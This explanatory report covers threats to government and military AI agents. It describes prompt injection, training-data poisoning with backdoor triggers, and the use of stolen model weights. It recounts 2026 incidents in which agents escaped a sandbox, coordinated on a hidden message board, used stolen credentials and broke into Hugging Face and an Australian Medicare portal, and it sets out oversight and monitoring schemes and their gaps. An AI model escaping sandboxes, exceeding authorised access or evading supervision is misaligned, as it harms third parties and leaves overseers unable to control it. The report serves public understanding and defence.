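An attacker who can't break into a government's network may still be able to get one of its AI agents to read a document. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as the same kind of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. If a web page or email contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the agent may follow it. Security specialists call this attack prompt injection.

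Suppose an analyst asks an agent to summarise foreign news reports, and an adversary has planted text in one of the pages telling the agent to leave out any mention of a certain port. A human reader would probably not notice the text. If the agent follows the instruction, the summary will still arrive on time and read well, so the analyst will have no reason to suspect tampering. The adversary can do this without access to the agency's network.

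The danger is greatest when an agent can read secret data, receive material from strangers and send information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. An attacker can hide an instruction in the outside material for the agent to find the secrets and send them to the attacker. The agent already has permission for each step, so the theft may look like ordinary work in the logs.

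Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. An agent on an isolated network, for example, can't email secrets to anyone. But a hidden instruction could still make it delete a file, lower the priority of a warning or change a proposed list of targets. Intelligence agencies can't easily stop reading material from strangers, since intercepted messages and foreign documents are much of what they collect.

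Excessive access rights make every such attack worse. An agent that needs access to one folder may receive all of its user's permissions because narrower ones take time to set up. Pentagon staff have already built hundreds of thousands of agents, and each one with broad access gives an attacker another possible way in. In one case from Anthropic's September account, criminals used no hidden instructions and went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

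### Corrupted data and stolen models

An adversary can also tamper with a system before anyone uses it, by planting material in its training data. Models learn from enormous collections of text and images, and nobody can inspect every item. The planted material may create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, an image model might recognise every kind of truck in its tests but miss trucks with a certain marking. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to expose this, because the testers don't know the trigger.

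Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), including researchers from AISI and Anthropic, found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that planting 250 documents in a model's training data was enough to create a backdoor, whether the model was small or about 20 times larger. The larger models learned from far more clean data, but this did not dilute the effect. However, the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model tested was much smaller than a frontier model. A subtler backdoor, such as one that biases military advice, may be harder to create.

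Many agents look things up in databases or keep notes between tasks. An attacker can influence such an agent by changing an entry in these records, which is easier than tampering with its training. The effects may outlast the attack if the agent copies the false entry into new reports.

An adversary who stole a copy of a model's weights, the numbers set during training, could remove its safeguards and use it without the developer noticing. The adversary could also test instructions on the copy until it found one that reliably misled the original. If the model was trained on secret material, the adversary might be able to extract some of it.

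Criminals have already stolen access to AI models without stealing the models themselves. Anthropic describes attackers who took an organisation's access key for AI services and used it for about three weeks to attack other victims. The organisation would have appeared to be the user, making the attackers harder to identify.

### How well do the defences work?

No single defence covers all of these attacks, so security teams combine several.

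| Defence | What it does | Its main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on incoming text | Block instructions that look hostile | Attackers can reword them and try again |
| Narrow access rights | Limit what a misled agent can reach | A useful agent still needs some access |
| Limits on outside connections | Make it harder to send secrets out | The agent can still give false advice or damage files |
| Approval for risky actions | Lets a person stop a harmful step | The person may see only the misled agent's account |
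| Checks on training data | Remove suspicious or untraceable material | Collections are too large to inspect fully |
| Tamper-resistant logs | Help investigators find and undo the damage | They don't stop an attack in progress |

Filters are easy to overrate. If a filter catches 99% of hidden instructions and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one will get through. A real attacker would do better by learning from each failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against hostile instructions and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the 12 had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks.

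Access limits are more dependable because they work even when the model is fooled. If an agent has no permission to send email, no wording in a document can give it that permission. Similarly, the scaffold, the program that carries out an agent's requests, can block any outgoing data that came from a secret file, regardless of the model's output.

But strict limits also make an agent less useful. An assistant that can't combine secret reports with public news, or contact another agency, saves an analyst much less time. An agency could instead split the work between two agents. One reads the outside material and has no secrets or tools, and the other has the secrets but receives only short, structured facts from the first. This blocks many instructions hidden in the outside material, although a false fact can still get through.

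### Will attackers or defenders gain first?

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before an enemy does. AISI ran several frontier models against one of its own systems and found that every model discovered problems worth fixing. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, lists other uses, such as investigating suspicious activity and automating the response. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study, describes work on using frontier models to defend the public sector.

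Defenders have advantages over attackers. They can give a model their own source code and network plans, and they don't need to hide. A software company can also send a fix to all its customers at once. But the fix protects only the customers who install it, and publishing it helps attackers work out what the flaw was.

Suppose attackers need 10 days after the fix appears to exploit the flaw, and an agency needs 30 days to install it.

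| Who becomes ten times faster | Attack ready after | Fix installed after | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 days | 30 days | 20 |
| Attackers only | 1 day | 30 days | 29 |
| Both | 1 day | 3 days | 2 |
| Defenders only | 10 days | 3 days | 0 |

The agency is much safer than before if both sides speed up equally, but AI only helps the attackers if the agency still waits for a monthly maintenance window. The balance therefore depends heavily on how fast an organisation can change its systems, which is often limited by staff, budgets and old equipment. Haigh wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to take systems offline if they can't be updated or monitored properly.

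Many organisations are far from that standard. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports on the NCSC's annual review, which found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with flaws in public-facing software, deceptive messages, misuse of genuine accounts or weaknesses in remote access. Attackers using AI don't need new methods while these familiar ones still work. In the same review, the NCSC says it expects repeated AI-powered attacks on UK infrastructure over the next two years.

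The balance also depends on who gets a new model first. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies and agencies so that they could fix important software before others had similar tools. In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models, and Anthropic complied by disabling the models for all customers. According to Finley, more than 100 security experts objected that this took good tools from defenders. They added that Mythos was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which suggests that restricting one company's models would not stop a determined attacker for long.

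Open-weight models, which anyone can download, will eventually give attackers similar abilities, and no company will be able to stop them by banning their accounts. According to AISI, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber skill in 2025, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't show whether they will catch up as quickly with the latest jumps in frontier models' abilities. A head start of a few months is useful to a bank that updates its systems every week, but of little use to a small water company whose control equipment is 20 years old.

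Defenders have fewer of these advantages in biology. AI may help scientists detect an outbreak or design a vaccine, but they still have to test, manufacture and deliver the vaccine. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, while even a fast vaccine takes months to reach a population, during which the disease can spread. Preventing AI models from helping attackers therefore matters more in biology than in cyber defence, even though the evidence that current models provide such help is weaker in biology.

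## Can people keep control of agents at work?

An agent can do damage even when no attacker has misled it. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems while working on tasks the companies had set. People can lose control of agents in at least three ways. An agent may do something nobody authorised. Supervisors may be unable to keep up with what their agents do. Or an institution may depend on a system so heavily that switching it off would be too disruptive. These problems need different remedies, because tighter permissions do little to help an overloaded supervisor, and hiring more supervisors doesn't restore skills that staff have lost.

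### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in a sandbox and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass the test. They had permission to attack practice targets, but not to leave the sandbox, use other people's credentials or enter another company's computers.

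OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis, though Fortune (2026) reports that the request covered only the events of 7 to 13 July. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. Hiding the solutions better might therefore not have prevented the attack. Neither OpenAI nor METR suggests that the agents set out to do damage. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

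OpenAI blames an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Impossible tasks are common in ordinary work. In May, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent one when it asked for a spreadsheet to be completed using linked files that the agent couldn't open. The agent kept looking for a way around the block and tried to break into a shared software store. Government offices have many dead links and missing access rights, and an agent that tries to get around every one could do a lot of harm.

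OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software store | Staff took it offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
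| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The break-in happened between 11 and 13 July, so the last warning came too late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on the earlier ones. OpenAI concedes that some could have led to an earlier response. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. The monitoring tools had partly worked, but the people who received the alerts did not see how serious they were.

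Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its role in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July, one day after this discovery and eight days after the break-in ended.

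The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a connected group of machines. They also used accounts at other companies as staging posts. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

Shutting the agents down took longer than finding them. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. A master switch works only if someone knows where every copy is, and OpenAI found another version still running after it had reported the whole family of research models shut down by 23 July. It stopped that version on 29 July.

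### The Medicare portal

Before dawn on 19 June, another OpenAI agent was working on a much more ordinary task, researching medical spending in Australia. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task required reading published figures, but it also read internal program files and settings and left a small test file on the server.

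Nobody noticed the break-in at the time. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI recorded the incident about 54 days after the break-in and took another 29 days to email the victim, a total delay of 83 days. At a parliamentary hearing, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand the facts first, but accepted that it should have told those affected much sooner. He also agreed that the break-in might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

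OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or other personal information. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the consequences for privacy minor. The number of similar cases is a larger concern. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of cybersecurity incidents involving its agents.

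### Anthropic's breaches and a British count

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were allowed to attack, but only within the exercise. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that the company had set up the tests incorrectly. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The earliest tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

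These incidents show that agents can exceed their authority, but give little idea of how often they do. In a small set of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), for a total of 19 actions. If each run elsewhere independently had the same chance of an unsanctioned action, there would be an 82% chance of at least one in 20 runs. But the count doesn't distinguish minor actions from dangerous ones, and the rate could be very different for other tasks.

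### Australia's response

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare incident. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that AI companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models go rogue. But the third recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government published the recommendations but not the review's findings, so outsiders can't check how well the recommendations address what went wrong.

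Albanese also promised national standards by the end of 2026 and a new safety regulator. The government will consider requiring companies to:

- maintain safety controls throughout a model's development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- report incidents promptly
- let independent evaluators assess their models
- publish their safety frameworks
- respond when standards and rules change

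Another recommendation, which officials will consider, is a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". It could apply to a developer that did not take reasonable measures to stop its model from causing harm. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Medicare break-in violated no current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Under the new offence, prosecutors would not have to prove that a company intended what its agent did. But courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable for a technology whose makers are still learning how it fails.

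A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the Medicare delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of recording the incident, Services Australia would have heard after about 57 days instead of 83. The deadline would not have made OpenAI find the break-in sooner or shortened the nine days the government took to pass on the news. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke says attackers now exploit a newly detected flaw in about 10 hours. OpenAI's email went unread for more than three times that long.

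Companies also have a reason not to look for incidents if every discovery could lead to a fine, so the government expects to give some protection from penalties to those that report on time. Parliament's AI committee, which ran a separate inquiry, supports similar protection in its final report. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), regulators could not use the reported information to impose penalties but could still investigate independently. The committee's 46 recommendations do not change the law by themselves, and the government plans legislation for 2027.

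### One supervisor, fifty agents

Supervisors can lose control even if every agent respects its permissions. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) argue that agents' abilities are growing faster than the means of overseeing them, a gap they call the "control deficit". The four researchers, from the US Army's cyber institute, based this on a literature review and their own discussions. It is an informed judgment rather than a measurement, though simple arithmetic supports part of it.

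Suppose one person supervises 50 agents, and each takes 20 actions an hour that deserve review. The supervisor then has 1,000 actions to review every hour, which leaves 3.6 seconds for each, with no breaks. If a proper check takes a minute, the supervisor can review 60 actions and 940 go unchecked. Checking all 1,000 would take 17 people, which might cancel much of the saving that led the agency to use agents.

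One answer is for the supervisor to check a random sample of actions. With 60 checks an hour, any given action has a 6% chance of review. An agent that makes the same mistake 12 times has a slightly better than even chance of being caught, and after 38 times the chance exceeds 90%. Sampling can therefore catch repeated mistakes, such as citing outdated reports. It will usually miss a single disastrous action, and a check made after the action can't prevent it.

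Under risk-based approval, an agent can run routine searches on its own but needs a supervisor's approval to delete files, send data externally or use a new account. Supervisors can then focus on the actions that could do the most harm.

| Share of actions that need approval | Approvals per hour | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 3.6 seconds |
| 10% | 100 | 36 seconds |
| 4% | 40 | 90 seconds |
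| 1% | 10 | 6 minutes |

At 4%, the supervisor has time to read each request. But the agency has to decide in advance which actions are risky, and the Hugging Face case shows how hard that is. OpenAI's agents started their message board by leaving notes in a software store they had permission to use, with credentials OpenAI had given them. A rule that approved routine use of the store would have let the notes through. Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look safe, so a supervisor who sees one request at a time may miss the pattern. The spies who misused Claude disguised their attack this way.

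Automatic stops can act faster than any person. The scaffold might halt an agent that contacts a forbidden address, exceeds a spending limit or starts creating accounts. Such a rule checks every action, but it catches only what its designers thought to measure. It also stops harmless work. If it wrongly halts one action in 500, a supervisor overseeing 1,000 actions an hour has to restart an agent twice an hour, and may soon ask for a looser limit. Stopping an agent can also be dangerous if it is reconfiguring a network or guiding an aircraft.

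Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has done. On 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control. The agency therefore has to clean up before it restarts anything.

Another AI system could review every action. OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on records from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. That is encouraging, but a test on records of a known attack can't measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms in normal work. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would send the supervisor 10 harmless actions an hour, which is manageable. At 10%, it would send 100, again leaving the supervisor 36 seconds for each. The reviewer may also share blind spots with the agents if both are built on similar models.

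OpenAI advises using several overlapping controls that don't depend on each other. In the example, a supervisor could approve the riskiest 2% of actions, check a sample of the rest and rely on automatic stops for clear violations. At 90 seconds each, approvals would take half the hour, leaving time for 30 one-minute checks. An agency that wanted closer supervision would have to run fewer agents per supervisor.

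### When staff can no longer do without the system

A supervisor who stops an agent has to get the work done another way, which requires people who still know how to do it. Research from aviation and medicine suggests that people may lose this ability. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills held up fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental work that the automation usually did, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. An officer taking over from an agent would mostly need these mental skills.

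Doctors who work with AI may lose some of their skill within months. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients examined before and after may explain some of the drop. No comparable study of intelligence analysts or targeting officers appears to have been published.

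Skill loss matters most when the machine is off and staff have to do the work themselves. It probably also worsens automation bias when the machine is running, because staff who can't do a task themselves will find it harder to notice a mistake.

An institution can also lose capacity even if its remaining staff keep their skills. Suppose 20 analysts each read 20 reports a day, and their agency then gives most of the reading to agents and keeps five analysts. If the agents go offline, the five can read only 100 of the day's 400 reports, so a three-day outage leaves 900 unread. The agency would be tempted to keep a faulty system running to avoid that backlog.

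When Anthropic disabled its latest models in June 2026 to comply with the Trump administration's order, every customer lost them at once. Using several suppliers, as Trump's memorandum requires, reduces the danger from such outages. It doesn't help with lost skills, though, since an analyst who can't work without one company's model probably can't work without another's. Replacing older software also makes agencies more dependent on AI. Maven has taken over the work of several earlier systems, and if the Pentagon dismantles those, it won't be able to switch Maven off without losing their functions too.

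Oversight can come to depend on AI. OpenAI says its models are helping it search about 50 petabytes of data for other cases of misaligned agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. People couldn't read that much, so the company has little choice but to use AI. But if the models overlook a type of misbehaviour, human staff are unlikely to find it.

An agency can measure its dependence on an AI system by switching it off for a day without warning and comparing the staff's speed and errors with those of an ordinary day. Regular exercises would also give staff practice in working without the system. The exercises take working time, so they are easy to cut from a budget until there is a real outage.

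### Do these cases apply to armed forces?

None of the publicly known incidents took place in a military deployment. Most happened during tests or research runs, several with safeguards off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack on Hugging Face to an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

A reassuring interpretation is that the incidents mainly show what happens when a developer removes a model's safeguards, tells it to hack something and gives it an impossible task. After the attack, OpenAI built a new test and found that models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product. Armed forces also run their most sensitive systems on isolated networks. They can limit agents to a few approved tools, so an agent that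 only drafts travel forms, for example, has little opportunity to attack anyone.

The less comforting reading starts with OpenAI's sandbox, which was also supposed to be isolated. The agents escaped through a service that OpenAI had provided so that they could get software safely, and military networks need similar services. The Medicare agent was doing the sort of research that an intelligence analyst might request, not taking a hacking test. The absence of known military cases may only mean that nobody has looked or that the records are secret. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching billions of old runs, and no armed force has published a comparable search.

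Safeguards that cut rule-breaking a hundredfold can still leave many incidents if agents are used often enough. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of test runs, and safeguards reduce that to one run in 10,000. An organisation that runs the agent 500,000 times a day would still have about 50 violations daily. Most might be trivial, but someone would have to find the serious ones.

Dotterrer and colleagues give another reason for caution about both readings. They argue that technical limits still stop agents from working well outside controlled environments, and that defensive agents trained by trial and error struggle on unfamiliar networks. The 2026 incidents weaken the first claim, since OpenAI's agents broke into live systems they had never practised on. But when hundreds of agents try many approaches, only one has to succeed, whereas a commander needs the particular agent on a mission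 to work. Agents that are too unreliable for a mission can therefore still be capable enough to cause an incident.

The cases probably apply best to military agents that work under conditions like those in the tests. Maven's target proposals and the office agents on GenAI.mil involve different tools and tasks, but the Army's planned attack agents are much closer to what was tested. An agent built to navigate an enemy's network on its own needs the abilities that OpenAI was measuring, and it can't do its job with filters that block hacking. The hundredfold reduction that OpenAI found in its public product may therefore not apply to such an agent.

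## Who decides which government uses are permitted?

An agent that follows its orders can still do harm if the orders are wrong. A government could use agents to spy on its citizens or to kill without human judgment. Better supervision within an agency wouldn't prevent this, because the supervisors would be carrying out the policy. Outside limits can come from legislation, international agreements or the terms on which a company sells its model. In 2026, company terms became the subject of a legal fight when the Pentagon tried to exclude Anthropic from military work because the company would not drop two restrictions.

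### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's military terms of use were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) adds that they allowed weapons development. The military terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

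That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Better models could eventually be reliable enough, but they would also strengthen the objection to surveillance.

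Defense Secretary Hegseth's January AI strategy had ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. When he met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the government would have little reason to compel the supply of a product it considered too dangerous to use.

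On 26 February, Amodei publicly accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access it wanted. At 3:47 pm the next day, over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and signed the formal designations on 3 March.

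The order also affected agencies outside the military. The Treasury and the State Department stopped using Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used it. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received Hegseth's letter, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

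| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is bad intent required? | Yes | No |
| What prompted the Pentagon | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Skipped procedures | Harmful, and a denial of due process | Harmless error |
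| Outcome | Anthropic won on most claims, 27 August | The Pentagon won 2–1, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon's written case was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the company had submitted unrebutted evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. It also can't see what staff ask the model. The government later dropped its claim about such access and argued that it could not trust Anthropic to build its models honestly.

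The appeals court in Washington accepted a version of that argument. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if it does so with "noble intentions". According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms.

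The California record makes both examples look weaker. The refusals it describes occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The dispute over an operation began with an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor. RedState reports that press articles in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

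Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the second law also required malicious intent. Frazier (2026) similarly objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats. The majority's reading is broad enough that the Pentagon might also be able to exclude a drone maker whose software prevents flights near airports, because that company deliberately limits what its product does too.

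The rulings can coexist because the laws define risk differently. But the judges also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, even though the cases rest on the same basic facts and record, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes. They may have disagreed partly because Lin also reviewed Trump's and Hegseth's angry social media posts as government actions, while the appeals court reviewed the formal order.

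Both rulings remain in effect. Lin's injunction blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own contracts. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

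Michael still calls Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying on 20 November that the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities". He also said Anthropic prohibits battlefield management and weapons development, a broader list than the two restrictions in the California record.

### May a supplier refuse?

The government's best argument is that it is accountable to the public. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but the public can't vote out a company's managers. If every supplier set its own limits on lawful operations, a commander might need to check dozens of terms of use before a battle. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this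 creates.

Michael says that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. If so, a decision in a crisis could depend on whether an executive answered the phone. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage restrictions.

In Anthropic's favour, refusing to sell a product for a certain use is different from commanding an army. An engine maker that won't certify an engine for untested conditions isn't setting military policy, and it may know better than the buyer how the engine fails. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch to one. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warns that the appeals ruling gives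 the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment.

The government's argument justifies buying from another supplier, which Lin's ruling allows. It is a much weaker justification for trying to cut a company off from customers with no connection to the military. But Anthropic's right to refuse gives the public little protection, because the company had no technical means of enforcing its military terms and the Pentagon can get a model with fewer conditions from a competitor.

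### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published allow all lawful purposes. They also prohibit its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, but this restriction doesn't apply where no such requirement exists. OpenAI said it would also keep its own safeguards, run the models only in the cloud and involve staff with security clearances.

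After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause in March against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. On paper, this addresses much of Anthropic's concern about surveillance, but the word "intentional" leaves room for dispute about Americans whose data an agency collects while looking for someone else. In an internal memo cited in Lin's order, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just won the business his company lost, but outsiders can't test OpenAI's claims without seeing the full contract.

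Google's terms are known mainly from press reports. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google's classified agreement allows use for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly says the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for Grok on classified networks. The Axios report did not describe any exceptions like Anthropic's.

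All three companies therefore leave most of the decision to existing law and policy. The protection their terms give depends on what those rules forbid.

### What the weapons directive requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, the latest revision that can be confirmed. Because it is an internal policy, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress, though a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of a change.

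Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches an area for enemy radars and strikes any it finds. The directive applies because the drone would select and engage targets by itself. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has chosen, but it does not cover unarmed vehicles, mines or cyber capabilities.

The Army must then design the drone so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". US officials have explained in international talks that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment does not require manual control. An officer might exercise enough judgment by deciding that the area contains enemy radars and few civilians, then setting the drone's boundaries and time limit, without anyone having to approve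 each strike.

The directive therefore does not ban fully autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. It does require the drone to stay within the commander's limits on time and area, or to stop or request further instructions if it can't. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, and there must be clear procedures for switching it on and off. Anyone who uses it must follow the law of war.

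Senior officials review such a weapon twice, in addition to legal reviews and testing:

- Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it.
- Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary among the three.

Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for urgent military need. Emil Michael, who negotiated against Anthropic's weapons restriction, is now the under secretary for research and therefore helps decide which autonomous weapons enter development.

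The directive's main strength is that it makes named officials answer for a weapon before anyone uses it. But all of them work for the department seeking the weapon, which weakens the directive as a limit on policy. Anthropic's restriction came from outside the department and was stricter, because it ruled out a use that the directive allows with approval.

### Can the government analyse data it buys?

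The Fourth Amendment protects Americans from unreasonable searches, but courts have not settled how it applies to data the government buys. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. The Court did not decide whether an agency needs a warrant to buy similar records from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information, often from phone apps.

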